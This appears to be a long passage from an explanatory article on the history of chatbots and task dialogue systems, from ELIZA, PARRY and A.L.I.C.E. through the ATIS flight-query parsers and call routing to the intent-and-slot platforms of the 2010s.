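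Taylor later used ELIZA for remedial tutoring in special relativity. Physics Today (1969) described a routine of an interview with the computer, some reading, a set of exercises and then a discussion of the exercises with the program. Paul Hayward of the same centre wrote the *ELIZA Scriptwriter's Manual* (1968). It covers a much extended version of ELIZA, whose scripting language, according to ELIZAGEN, seems to have contained an interpreter for MAD-SLIP, the language ELIZA itself was written in. According to Shrager (2024), the 1966 program could only react to each message, whereas the extended one let script writers build in decisions based on logic.

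Other scripts have turned up in the archives, some as listings and some only as printed output. Berry and colleagues mention ARITHM, which teaches mathematics, SPACKS, which deals with Barry Spacks's poetry about the concentration camp at Belsen, and a parody of Richard Nixon. *Reading ELIZA* (Marino and Berry, 2024) credits Walter Daniels with SPACKS and with two other scripts, INTRVW and FVP1, whose programming is much more elaborate than DOCTOR's. Sarah Ciston's IEEE Spectrum article *The First Chatbot's Multiple Personalities* (2026) contrasts the recovered code with the popular memory of ELIZA as a kindly therapist. It accompanies the MIT Press book *Inventing ELIZA* by Ciston, Berry and colleagues (2026), which presents the system as far more sophisticated than earlier accounts had allowed. The surviving scripts and printouts support that description of what people built, but they are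 poor evidence of how well the lessons worked, and nobody can rerun the lessons on the original program without the later source code.

### What Weizenbaum wanted ELIZA for

Shrager goes further in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, arguing that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine prints, and that DOCTOR was only a demonstration that became more famous than the research it was meant to serve.

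Much of his evidence comes from the time. The title of the 1966 paper presents ELIZA as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In that paper Weizenbaum proposed experiments, such as gradually making ELIZA worse to find out how bad it must get before people stop believing in it. Four years earlier he had written about a simple program for the board game gomoku, and had been less interested in its strategy than in the illusion of spontaneity it created. In March 2024 ELIZAGEN announced the discovery of an outline, signed by Weizenbaum, for a companion paper. The outline begins with the observation that people can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment of what they said, and it includes plans for experiments on how conversations recover from misunderstandings.

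Weizenbaum never ran these experiments, but researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital took up the idea. They used ELIZA with a script called YAPYAP to keep one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel kept transcripts of their subjects' sessions. According to ELIZAGEN, these are the only known conversations between real people and the original program.

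Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), gives a later, simpler account. McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum, wrote that he had made a small question-answering program and wondered whether simple rules could produce replies that seemed complex. He often drove to work with Victor Yngve, who had developed a pattern-matching language, and the result was ELIZA, which by her account was meant to simulate, or caricature, a session with a therapist. Weizenbaum compared the illusion to talk at a cocktail party, where people give a fitting reply to something they have only half understood, and said, "It's not cheating."

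The title and the outline deserve more weight than recollections from a decade later. They show that Weizenbaum had the research in mind by the time he published, but not that it was why he started. Shrager's own reading has changed. In *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* (2021), he described the program as "intended as a general conversational agent". The 1967 paper also points to a second aim. In it, Weizenbaum suggested that DOCTOR might be useful for analysing conversations between two people, but wrote that much of his motivation came from attempts to make a computer understand what a person might tell it.

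## How far did hand-written rules get in open conversation?

Weizenbaum avoided the need for general knowledge by giving DOCTOR a role in which almost any reply would do, and later by narrowing the task. Other programmers let users raise any subject and tried to supply what ELIZA lacked. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford University, gave a program moods that lasted from one reply to the next. Richard Wallace relied on having many rules, and his chatbot A.L.I.C.E. ended up with about 200 times as many as the original ELIZA.

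### PARRY, a simulated patient

Colby's program, PARRY, reversed the roles in DOCTOR. The person at the keyboard was the psychiatrist, and the program played a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the 1971 version. Interviewers could bring up anything they liked, one sentence at a time.

Colby's theory was that paranoid people, unlike most people, first search every remark for hostile intentions. PARRY therefore began by comparing each sentence with hand-written patterns and classing it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. The result changed three numbers, labelled fear, anger and mistrust.

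| Interviewer's remark | How PARRY classed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "You are mentally ill" | Insult | Anger rises |
| "You belong in a hospital" | Attempt to control the patient | Anger rises |
| "We will give you electric shock" | Direct threat | Fear rises |
| "Does the Mafia know you are here?" | Threat from someone else | Fear rises |
| "I would like to help you" | Benevolent | All three fall |

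Mistrust depended on both fear and anger, so it rose when either did. Neutral and kind remarks lowered all three numbers.

PARRY took its replies from lists of prewritten sentences. It chose the list according to the class of the remark, the current topic, the topics already discussed and its three numbers for anger, fear and mistrust. If the interviewer insulted it when anger was high and fear and mistrust were moderate, it used a list of hostile counter-attacks such as "Do you know what you are doing?" The numbers carried over from one exchange to the next, so the same remark could get a different answer later in the interview. When no pattern matched, PARRY asked what the interviewer meant, went on with the topic or started a new one.

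In the transcript that Colby and Hilf printed, PARRY gives its name as Harold Smith and complains that people stare at him. It mentions a visit to a racetrack, then crooked gambling there, then the power of gangsters. When asked how he likes the hospital, PARRY answers, "I don't communicate very much with others." This doesn't answer the question, but a reader who expects a suspicious patient will probably take it as evasion. PARRY's paranoia made its failures less noticeable, much as a therapist's reticence did for DOCTOR.

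Colby and Hilf tested whether experts could tell PARRY from a real patient. They adapted a test the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed one paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and told them that one interview in each pair was with a program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 per cent) picked the right one. Colby and Hilf also sent the pairs to 100 members of a computing society, in case people who knew about programs would do better. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 per cent) were right.

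Both groups did about as well as chance, but the study's design helped PARRY a good deal. Colby and Hilf didn't tell the eight interviewers that a program was involved, to avoid "irrelevant questions", the kind a suspicious interviewer would have used to expose it. The judges had only the text of someone else's polite interview. Colby and Hilf admitted that the 1971 program would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing themselves. The sample was also small, at 41 answers, so the true share of psychiatrists who could spot PARRY might have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent.

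Colby later reported a stricter test, in which ten psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY and judged after every exchange whether they were talking to a person. Five correctly identified the program, which is again no better than chance, though ten judges are too few to show much.

### A.L.I.C.E. and its 41,000 categories

Wallace began the chatbot A.L.I.C.E. in 1995 and put it on the web, where anyone could talk to it. *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, his undated draft from about 2002, describes the chatbot and AIML (Artificial Intelligence Markup Language), the format he designed for its rules. More than 500 volunteers worked on the project.

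AIML is made up of *categories*, each pairing a pattern with a reply. Wallace called the reply a template, but unlike the templates in Home Assistant, it produces output. A pattern consists of words and two wildcards, `_` and `*`, each standing for one or more words. The trade site Game Developer explains that the pattern has to match the whole message, whereas an ELIZA keyword could appear anywhere in it. To react to "mother" wherever it appears, an AIML author therefore writes four categories, for the word alone, at the start, in the middle and at the end.

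Several patterns often fit the same message, so A.L.I.C.E. chooses between them word by word. At each word it tries `_` first, then the exact word, then `*`. Suppose the chatbot has the patterns `WHO IS SOCRATES` and `WHO IS *`. "Who is Socrates?" matches the first pattern exactly, while "Who is Plato?" has no exact match for its third word and falls back on `*`. If an author then adds `_ SOCRATES`, that pattern answers "Who is Socrates?" instead, because the program tries `_` before it looks for "who". ELIZA's script writers resolved such conflicts by ranking the keywords. In AIML the order depends on how the author writes the pattern, but one careless `_` can still override a more exact rule.

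The program stores its patterns as a tree, which Wallace compared to folders on a disk. Patterns that begin with "who" share one branch, those that continue with "is" share the next, and the reply sits at the end like a file. The program usually goes straight down one path, so its speed depends little on how many categories it has.

A category can also use an instruction named `srai` to rewrite the message and send the result back through the matcher. A category with the pattern `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS` rewrites the message as "who is" plus the text the wildcard matched. Another category splits any message that starts with "yes" and answers the two parts separately. "Yes, do you know who Socrates is" becomes "yes" and "do you know who Socrates is", and the second part becomes "who is Socrates", which has a reply. Authors used the same instruction for synonyms, so that "hi", "howdy" and "hola"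 all got the reply for "hello", and for spelling mistakes such as "your a" for "you're a". If two categories rewrite a message into each other's patterns, the program loops forever, a risk Wallace accepted to keep the language simple.

Wallace used a method he named *targeting* to decide which categories to write. The program logged every message that matched only through a wildcard and proposed a new pattern one word longer. A person then wrote the reply. Wallace thought people were bad at guessing what others would type, and he considered the web's supply of real messages the only significant innovation since ELIZA. By his count, A.L.I.C.E. had about 41,000 categories, compared with about 200 in the original ELIZA.

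When a message matched no other pattern, A.L.I.C.E. used a category with the pattern `*` and picked a remark at random from a long list, such as "What's your favorite movie?", so its replies were not deterministic.

A.L.I.C.E. won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test, in 2000 and 2001. In 2001, ten judges spent about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, eight connected to programs and two to people, and ranked them from least to most human. A.L.I.C.E. came first among the programs, and one judge ranked it above one of the two people. Joseph Weintraub had won the first contest in 1991 with a program based on ELIZA, and he won again in 1992, 1993 and 1995. Bruce Wilcox later won with programs written in ChatScript, a rule language whose patterns can look for a word anywhere in the message, so "mother" needs one rule instead of four.

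### The ELIZA effect

Wallace was open about relying on pretence. He argued that Turing's test rewards a machine for appearing human, and that people at parties often do much the same. Users' readiness to imagine what a program lacks is called the *ELIZA effect*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) credits the term to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, writing in 1995.

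The usual example is Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA. In Weizenbaum's own 1967 account, which *Weizenbaum's Secretary* reproduces, she knew it was a machine. People often retell the story as one of deception. In Wallace's version, staff at MIT took the program for a real therapist, and a secretary was outraged to learn that Weizenbaum could read the logs. Weizenbaum's account is first-hand and closer to the event, and it makes the effect stranger, since she wanted privacy even though she knew ELIZA was a program.

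Weizenbaum's alarm grew over the following decade. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that a very short time with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, list the wish for private conversations among the reactions that shocked him. He was also shocked that therapists proposed automated therapy and that people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language.

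The book's central argument is about what people should hand over to computers. A companion slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, points out that Weizenbaum attacked some uses of AI, not the possibility of it. He criticized the habit of treating every question as a technical one. He told of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but thought a moral objection would not be enough, so they proposed using landmines widely instead. He wrote that since nobody could make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", a line quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*.

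By Weizenbaum's argument, a program with better replies than ELIZA's would be just as unfit to act as a therapist, and more tempting to use as one. The argument's weak point is the premise that computers cannot be wise, which he stated as a fact about his own time. Wallace found Weizenbaum's book "a bit quaint" and thought that Weizenbaum, by encouraging ELIZA's critics, had blocked research on one of MIT's most interesting programs.

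### ELIZA in modern Turing tests

The Loebner contest ended in 2020 with its grand prize unclaimed, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023). Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, then ran a series of larger, better controlled tests. They included ELIZA in each one, using a modern Python version of DOCTOR. If judges could not recognize even ELIZA as a machine, a good score for a language model might only mean that the judges were careless or guessing.

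In the 2023 test, visitors to a public website chatted for up to five minutes with one partner, a person or a program, and then decided which it was. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) repeated this with 500 paid participants from a research recruitment site, who each played once. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the judge talked to a person and a program side by side and had to choose which was human, as Turing had proposed. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a 15-minute version. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took each partner for the human.

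| Test | ELIZA | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner | 22% | GPT-4 50%, GPT-3.5 20% (best prompt for each) | 66% |
| 2024, one partner | 22% | GPT-4 54%, GPT-3.5 50% | 67% |
| 2025, two partners | 23% | GPT-4.5 73%, GPT-4o 21% | The rest of each program's games |
| 2026, two partners, 15 minutes | 17% | GPT-5 59% | The rest of each program's games |

In 2025, GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Without the character, it fell to 36 per cent, not significantly better than ELIZA among either the students or the paid recruits who took part, even though its knowledge and reasoning had not changed. GPT-4o, which also had no such instructions, could write essays and computer code but did slightly worse than ELIZA.

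Judges' reasons help to explain this. In 2024 most of those who recognised ELIZA mentioned unnatural replies and a lack of awareness of context. Many who took ELIZA for a person in the side-by-side test did so because it didn't behave as they thought an AI would. One judge wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude," and another found it sarcastic. By then people expected a chatbot to be helpful and polite, but ELIZA dodges questions and answers them with its own. Jones and Bergen conclude that a score in the test shows how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of a machine. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

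Expectations don't fully explain the results, since ELIZA scored well below 50 per cent in every test. In the five-minute side-by-side games, judges who talked to ELIZA for longer were less accurate, perhaps because those who spotted it ended the game early. When everyone had to stay for 15 minutes, ELIZA won only 16 of 95 games.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judges with programs, which had to decide which partner was human in 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute side-by-side games. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 correctly identified ELIZA as the machine every time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, had the best overall score, 89 per cent, but scored only 59 per cent against ELIZA. It looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, whereas ELIZA's replies come from sentences that Weizenbaum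 wrote. Some of the human judges seem to have made a similar mistake by looking for something like ChatGPT.

These scores are a poor measure of the ELIZA effect. A judge who takes ELIZA for a rude stranger thinks it is human but doesn't credit it with much understanding, whereas Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program and still felt understood. Turing had anticipated part of the problem. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he already knew in 1948 that people easily imagine intelligence in a machine, and that they stop once they can explain and predict its behaviour. He wanted average judges partly because he expected experts to explain the machine's intelligence away.

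### Where the rules ran out

Wallace believed that open conversation was more predictable than it looked. About 2,000 words covered 95 per cent of the first words people typed to A.L.I.C.E., and after a given first word there were on average fewer than two choices for the next. He also found that messages roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common message turns up half as often as the most common, and the third a third as often, so it made sense to write replies to the most common ones first.

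The same law shows why there are always more rules to write. Suppose people send a million different messages in these proportions, and each rule answers one of them. Rules for the 10,000 most common messages would cover about 68 per cent of what people send. The next 10,000 rules would add only about 5 percentage points, and adding 5 more would take another 20,000. Wildcards and rewriting reduce the number of rules needed, but mostly by handling different phrasings of the same question. `DO YOU KNOW WHO * IS` covers one way of asking about anybody, but somebody still has to write separate replies for Socrates and Plato. Even with 41,000 categories, Wallace reported that a significant percentage of messages usually reached the final `*`.

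Rules for context were harder to write than rules for vocabulary. An AIML category can be set to apply only after a particular sentence from the chatbot, so that "yes" after "Do you like movies?" gets "What is your favorite movie?" This is enough for a knock-knock joke. In Wallace's example, the user says "banana" twice and then "orange". When the user gives the punchline, "Orange you glad I didn't say banana", A.L.I.C.E. answers "Ha ha very funny". It would have given that answer to almost anything after "Orange who?", because it kept no record of the user saying "banana".

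A category could be written to store a fact for later, for example that "he" now means Samuel Clemens. But if the next message mentions another man and matches a category without that instruction, "he" still means Clemens. Wallace thought this mattered little, because in most casual talk each reply depends only on the message before it. That may be true of casual talk, but someone explaining a problem expects the listener to remember how it began. PARRY kept its three numbers for a whole interview, but it did not record which remarks had raised them, and it started every new interview from the same values.

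Neither program could work out anything that its authors had not provided for. Colby and Hilf wrote that a better PARRY would need a rich store of beliefs from which to draw inferences. Turing's 1950 paper includes an imaginary conversation in which the machine, asked for a sonnet, replies that it never could write poetry. Wallace copied the reply into A.L.I.C.E. word for word, and it works for a sonnet on any subject. In the same conversation the machine adds two numbers incorrectly, and Wallace remarked that A.L.I.C.E. often made similar wild guesses at arithmetic. AIML can run another program and put its result into the reply, so an author could have written a pattern to recognise a request for a sum and pick out the numbers, then passed them to a calculator.

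## How did task dialogue come to be built around intents and slots?

A.L.I.C.E. could answer vaguely because nothing depended on the answer. A program that books flights has to collect particular facts, such as the city and the date, and an error can put somebody on the wrong plane. Programmers therefore organised such programs around collecting these facts. That design became the list of intents and slots behind most commercial chatbots of the 2010s.

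### GUS and its frame

In 1977, Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described GUS, a program that played a travel agent and could arrange only a simple return trip to a city in California. The client typed ordinary English, and the program kept the details in a *frame*, a kind of form with named slots. Each slot accepted one type of value, such as a city or a date. Programmers could attach small procedures to a slot, which ran when the program filled the slot or needed its value. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), credits GUS with introducing the frames that people still build task dialogue around.

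The conversation that Bobrow and colleagues printed begins with GUS asking where the client wants to go. The client's answer, "I want to go to San Diego on May 28", also gives the date, so GUS does not ask for it. GUS then asks what time the client wants to leave, and the client answers a different question: "I must be in San Diego before 10 am". In simplified form, the frame changes like this:

| Slot | After the first answer | After the second answer |
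|---|---|---|
| Destination | San Diego | San Diego |
| Date | 28 May | 28 May |
| Departure time | Empty | Empty |
| Arrival time | Empty | Before 10 am |

GUS analysed the grammar of the second answer, so it connected "10 am" with being in San Diego and filled the arrival slot. A program that only searched the answer for a time would have found "10 am" and looked for a plane leaving at ten. The departure slot stayed empty, but GUS had enough to choose a flight, and it offered one that landed at 9.15.

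GUS also accepted fragments as answers. When it asked for the client's return date, it stored a partial sentence, roughly "I want to return on...", and completed it with the client's reply. GUS took much of its context from the question it had just asked and the slots still empty, whereas the 1967 ELIZA had taken its context from whichever script was running. Bobrow and colleagues warned that programs like theirs could fail completely when a user strayed only slightly from the behaviour the programmers expected.

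### Phoenix and the air-travel tests

The published evidence for GUS was one printed conversation. The first large measurements came from the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests, which the US Defense Department's research agency ran in the first half of the 1990s. Volunteers solved assigned travel problems by talking to a computer with a flight database. Each laboratory's program turned the speech into text, the text into a frame and the frame into a database query. The organisers compared the result with a reference answer, so a program got no credit for a plausible but wrong reply.

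Wang, Deng and Acero (2005), in *An Introduction to Statistical Spoken Language Understanding*, give a simplified set of ATIS frames. "Show me flights from Seattle to Boston" maps to the frame ShowFlight, with Seattle in the departure city slot and Boston in the arrival city slot. Choosing the frame is the same task as choosing an intent. A frame for cancelling a flight can reuse the same two slots.

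Carnegie Mellon University's Phoenix program filled these frames using a *semantic grammar*, which sorts phrases by their use in the task, such as "departure city" or "fare", rather than sorting words into nouns and verbs. In *Recent Improvements in the CMU Spoken Language Understanding System* (1994), Ward and Issar describe about 70 small grammars, one for each slot, with no grammar for the whole sentence. Each contains word patterns in which some words are required and others are optional.

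In the utterance "uh, show me the, the flights on Friday from Boston to Denver", Phoenix matches "on Friday" with its grammar for dates, "from Boston" with the one for departure cities, and "to Denver" with the one for arrival cities. These phrases can come in any order, whereas a grammar for whole sentences would need six arrangements for these three details and 120 for five. Phoenix skips words that fit no pattern, including the "uh" and the repeated "the". It builds several candidate frames at once and chooses the one that accounts for the most words. If that frame accounts for too few, Phoenix rejects the utterance.

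Choosing the right frame sometimes required facts about the world. "I need fares from Milwaukee to Long Beach airport" is probably about plane tickets, but "I need fares from Milwaukee to General Mitchell International airport" is about a taxi or a bus, because that airport is in Milwaukee. The two sentences have the same structure, so Phoenix first interpreted both as questions about ground transport. The part of the system that queried the database detected that Long Beach is nowhere near Milwaukee and requested the parser's next-best frame. This correction ran twice in the December 1993 test and was right both times.

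Phoenix came first in that test. It gave wrong answers to 9.3 per cent of the questions when it worked from a human transcript, and to 13.2 per cent when it worked from speech. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* that the scores covered only the 80 per cent of test utterances that counted as answerable. A travel agent would also have to handle requests like those in the remaining fifth.

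Most of the failures came from gaps in the grammar's coverage. Ward and Issar had about 20,000 recorded utterances to consult while writing it, and concentrated on the half that had reference answers. The grammar included "snack" but not "snacks", which appeared in the test question "are snacks served on Tower Air". It also had "distance" but not "distances", and "not more than" a price but not "not exceeding" one. In the test of November 1992, gaps in coverage had caused 75 per cent of the errors on questions that made sense alone and 69 per cent of those on questions that depended on earlier ones. A nearly identical version of Phoenix had an error rate of about 4 per cent on one batch of annotated utterances and about 18 per cent on a newer batch, collected after the organisers extended the database to 46 cities.

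Phoenix tolerated hesitation by skipping words, but this also meant that part of a request could be lost unnoticed. If the parser drops "not exceeding", the traveller may get a list of flights with no price limit. Home Assistant's matcher requires the whole utterance to fit, so it would report a failure. According to Wang and colleagues, the main difficulty of the field is that a parser loose enough for real speech will also accept wrong interpretations.

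### Learning the patterns from examples

AT&T's laboratory took another route with a system named CHRONUS. Pieraccini and Levin, in *A Learning Approach to Natural Language Understanding*, treat a sentence as a message that starts out as a meaning and reaches the listener as words. The program has to work backwards. For the words W, it chooses the meaning M for which

P(M) × P(W | M)

is largest. The first factor is how often people mean M at all, and the second is how likely they are to use these words when they do. Both come from counting labelled examples.

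Suppose the examples contain 1,000 phrases with a city, of which 600 name the arrival city and 400 the departure city. Speakers used "for" in 60 of the arrival phrases ("flights for Boston") and in 4 of the departure phrases. For a new "for Boston", the arrival reading scores 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.060 and the departure reading 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so the program chooses arrival without anyone having written a rule about "for". Words that never appeared in the examples get a small probability instead of zero, so an unseen word lowers the score of every reading, and the other words determine the choice. This doesn't help when the meaning depends on the unseen word. If "snacks" never appeared in the examples, the program can't tell from the other words that the traveller is asking about food.

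Pallett and colleagues list the 1993 entries only by laboratory, but AT&T's was presumably CHRONUS. It was wrong on 10.2 per cent of the questions when working from transcripts, 0.9 points more than Phoenix, a difference of about seven questions out of 773. From speech it was wrong on 24.6 per cent. Most of that gap probably came from AT&T's speech recogniser, which got 9.0 per cent of the words wrong, more than twice the rate of Carnegie Mellon's. Levin and Pieraccini (1995), in *Concept-based spontaneous speech understanding system*, report state-of-the-art accuracy in the 1994 test.

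CHRONUS, however, relied partly on rules. Pieraccini, Tzoukermann and colleagues, in *Progress Report on the Chronus System* (1992), had combined it with a more traditional technique because they had too little training data. Miller, Stallard and colleagues, in *A Fully Statistical Approach to Natural Language Interfaces* (1996), note that it still needed a large hand-written part. They did without rules altogether, trained every stage on about 4,000 sentences, and got 21.6 per cent of the December 1994 test wrong.

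The 1993 test contained 448 questions that made sense without the rest of the conversation, and later researchers reused them. He and Young (2005), in *Spoken Language Understanding using the Hidden Vector State Model*, trained a parser with no hand-written rules on 4,978 utterances. Wang and colleagues built a hybrid in which hand-written grammars and lists recognised the slot values, such as cities and dates, and a trained model handled the words between them, which vary more from speaker to speaker.

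| System | Rules or training | Wrong from transcripts | Wrong from speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, 1993 | Hand-written | 6.0% | 8.9% |
| AT&T, 1993 | Trained, with hand-written parts | 7.4% | 22.1% |
| He and Young, 2005 | Trained | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2005 | Trained, with hand-written slot values | 5.3% | No comparable figure |

He and Young call their parser comparable to the original ATIS systems. That was true of the field as a whole, but even after twelve more years of research, the parser made twice as many errors on transcripts as the best hand-written grammar. The hybrid made about three fewer errors than Phoenix, too few to show that it was better. The more useful result is that it needed about 1,700 labelled sentences and was nearly as accurate with half of them. An earlier trained system had used more than 6,000 sentences and done worse.

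### Why developers gave up writing grammars

Developers said they abandoned hand-written grammars mostly because of the labour involved; on these figures, accuracy gave them no reason to. Wang and colleagues list four problems: people make mistakes when they write grammars, they need several rounds to tune them, they must know both linguistics and engineering, and the finished grammar is expensive to maintain. When users phrase things in new ways, an expert, sometimes the system's original designer, has to add those phrasings to the grammar. Labelling a sentence with its meaning takes no such expertise, and a developer can retrain a model on the sentences users actually send.

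He and Young's labels took even less work, because they were extracted automatically from the database queries that came with the ATIS utterances. But somebody had to write those queries and pay for the recordings. A company starting a new service has no recordings, and Wang and colleagues concede that this makes a large training set impractical in the early stages, just when a developer most needs the program to work. Hand-written rules work better at launch, which helps explain why developers were slow to replace them. *A Data-Driven Spoken Language Understanding System* reports that most sites in the DARPA Communicator programme, the successor to ATIS, still used Phoenix or a similar parser. In 2005, He and Young wrote that most deployed systems still had hand-written rules.

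The second reason was paraphrase. The words Phoenix missed in its test were ordinary English. A grammar writer can add any of them in a minute, but it is hard to notice beforehand that they are missing. Ward and Issar had been extending the grammar by hand, adding "Tuesday" when they saw "Monday", and thought that doing this more thoroughly would have caught all the examples they printed.

Speech recognition errors were the third. Phoenix coped with them rather well. The recogniser made at least one mistake in about 154 of the 773 answerable questions, but only about 30 of these mistakes spoiled an answer that Phoenix would otherwise have got right. He and Young added recorded car noise to the test speech. At a moderately high level of noise, the recogniser's word errors roughly tripled, while wrong answers rose by a factor of only 1.7. The experiment shows that a trained parser can withstand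 recognition errors, but He and Young did not run a hand-written parser on the same noisy speech, so it does not show that a trained parser withstands them better.

Wang and colleagues found a more specific advantage. A speech recogniser needs an estimate of which word sequences are likely, and they replaced the usual general estimate with their trained model of flight requests. In a commercial recogniser, the share of wrong words rose from 8.2 to 12.0 per cent, but slot errors fell from 11.6 to 9.8 per cent. With a second recogniser, slot errors fell only from 9.0 to 8.8 per cent. Developers can also give a recogniser a hand-written grammar, but it handles hesitations badly, and a parser that skips words runs too late to help the recogniser.

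### "How may I help you?"

Telephone companies needed language understanding for a simpler job, sending callers to the right place. AT&T's system opened with "How may I help you?" and let people answer however they liked. Riccardi, Gorin and colleagues, in *A Spoken Language System for Automated Call Routing* (1997), describe the aim as extracting a small number of actions from the speech of a very large number of untrained users. The system sorted calls into 14 types, including collect calls and requests for an area code, plus "other" for everything else.

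The program learned from recorded calls which fragments of speech went with which call type. Fragments included "made a long distance" and "the area code for", and some, such as "it on my credit", were not grammatical units. If 40 of 50 training calls containing a fragment were refund requests, the program gives a new call containing it an 80 per cent chance of being one too. It combines the evidence from all the fragments it finds and picks the most likely type. It doesn't need to understand the caller's story about a wrong number, as long as the speech recogniser picks up "credit" and a few other fragments.

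A 2015 tutorial at the AI conference IJCAI rates the callers' language in this task as highly natural and the set of possible meanings as small. That combination suits a classifier, since callers can describe a billing problem in many ways but there are few places to send the complaint. It suits hand-written rules poorly, because they need a pattern for each phrasing. Gorin, Riccardi and Wright (1999), in *How May I Help You?*, wanted a machine that acts on "what people actually say, in contrast to what one would like them to say".

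Most telephone systems instead asked the questions themselves. From 2000 many companies wrote these *directed dialogues* in VoiceXML, a markup language that AT&T, IBM, Lucent and Motorola had designed together. A VoiceXML page contains a form, and each field in the form has a spoken prompt and a grammar of acceptable answers. The program plays the prompt for the first empty field, fills the field if the caller's answer fits the grammar, and moves on to the next empty field. If the answer doesn't fit, the program plays an apology the developer has written and asks again.

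This is GUS's frame with most of the flexibility removed. A caller asked "Which city are you leaving from?" might answer "I need to be in Denver by Friday", which a grammar containing only city names would reject. VoiceXML also allowed a grammar for the whole form, which could fill in the arrival city and the date from that one sentence and leave the program to ask again about the departure city. According to Speech Technology's *Escaping from Directed Dialogues*, many designers didn't use it, and experienced callers found the resulting dialogues tedious.

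The restriction made systems easier to build, however. With a question like "Which city are you leaving from?", the developer had to foresee only the answers to that question, and the recogniser had to distinguish "Boston" only from other likely answers, such as "Austin". Open questions also cost more, which Speech Technology's *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing* attributes to higher licence fees and more hours of professional services. Many companies therefore combined open and directed questions. Speech Technology's *Nuance Installs NLP System for Nordic Telco* describes a system that, like most of its kind, allowed free speech for the first question only and then returned to directed dialogue. Nuance, the supplier, reported that it routed 80 per cent of calls successfully.

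### The platforms of the 2010s

By the early 2000s researchers had separated intents from slots, as modern systems do. Wang, Acero and colleagues, in *Combination of Statistical and Rule-Based Approaches for Spoken Language Understanding*, set out to find which task the writer of an ATIS sentence wanted, and then the value of each slot. In the next decade large companies turned this approach into services that a web developer could use in an afternoon. Amazon opened its Alexa voice assistant in 2015 to outside developers, who wrote small applications for it called skills. Microsoft offered LUIS, Google bought the company behind Dialogflow in 2016, and Amazon added Lex for chatbots. Rasa was an open-source alternative that companies could run on their own machines.

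The vocabulary differs, but the parts are nearly the same.

| Platform | What the developer writes for each intent | Name for the details | Provision for requests outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa skills | Sample utterances | Slots | Fallback intent |
| Amazon Lex | Sample utterances | Slots | Fallback intent |
| Dialogflow | Training phrases | Parameters | Fallback intent |
| LUIS | Example utterances | Entities | "None" intent |
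| Rasa | Training examples | Entities | Minimum confidence score |

A developer who wants a flight-booking bot creates an intent for booking, writes one or two dozen sentences a customer might use, and marks the cities and dates in them. The platform trains a classifier on the sentences, along with a second model that picks out the marked details. The classifier then matches "I need to be in Denver by Friday" to the booking intent, even if the developer never thought of that sentence. Because the departure city is missing, the bot asks for it in words the developer wrote. Once the bot has all the details, the developer's code makes the booking, and the bot confirms it by filling in the flight number and time in a prewritten reply.

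The platforms replaced the grammar, but people still wrote the list of intents, the questions and the replies, and decided the order of the conversation. Two dozen example sentences, far too few in 1993, were now enough, partly because the classifier no longer had to learn English from them. Rasa's 2017 version, for example, started from numerical representations of words that other researchers had computed from huge amounts of text, so an example with "flight" also helped the classifier interpret sentences with "plane".

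The sample utterances misled some developers because they look like templates. An Alexa developer may write "book a flight to {city}", with the slot in curly brackets as in a Home Assistant template, but Alexa uses the sentence as an example to generalise from. It can even return a value that isn't on the developer's list of cities. Dialogflow could run both a grammar-based matcher and a trained one, and take the higher-scoring result. Rasa moved furthest from rules, also training a model on sample conversations to choose the bot's next step. Its makers later argued against using a fixed list of intents.

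Most "intent-based" bots of the period were therefore already partly statistical. Even a bot with entirely scripted replies could misclassify a request because of its classifier's weights, and its developer had no rule to look up and correct. Developers usually added the misclassified sentence to the right intent and retrained the classifier. Because the intents compete for every utterance, retraining could also make the bot misclassify sentences it had been handling correctly, so careful teams reran a list of test sentences after each change.

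## How does a deterministic intent parser work today?

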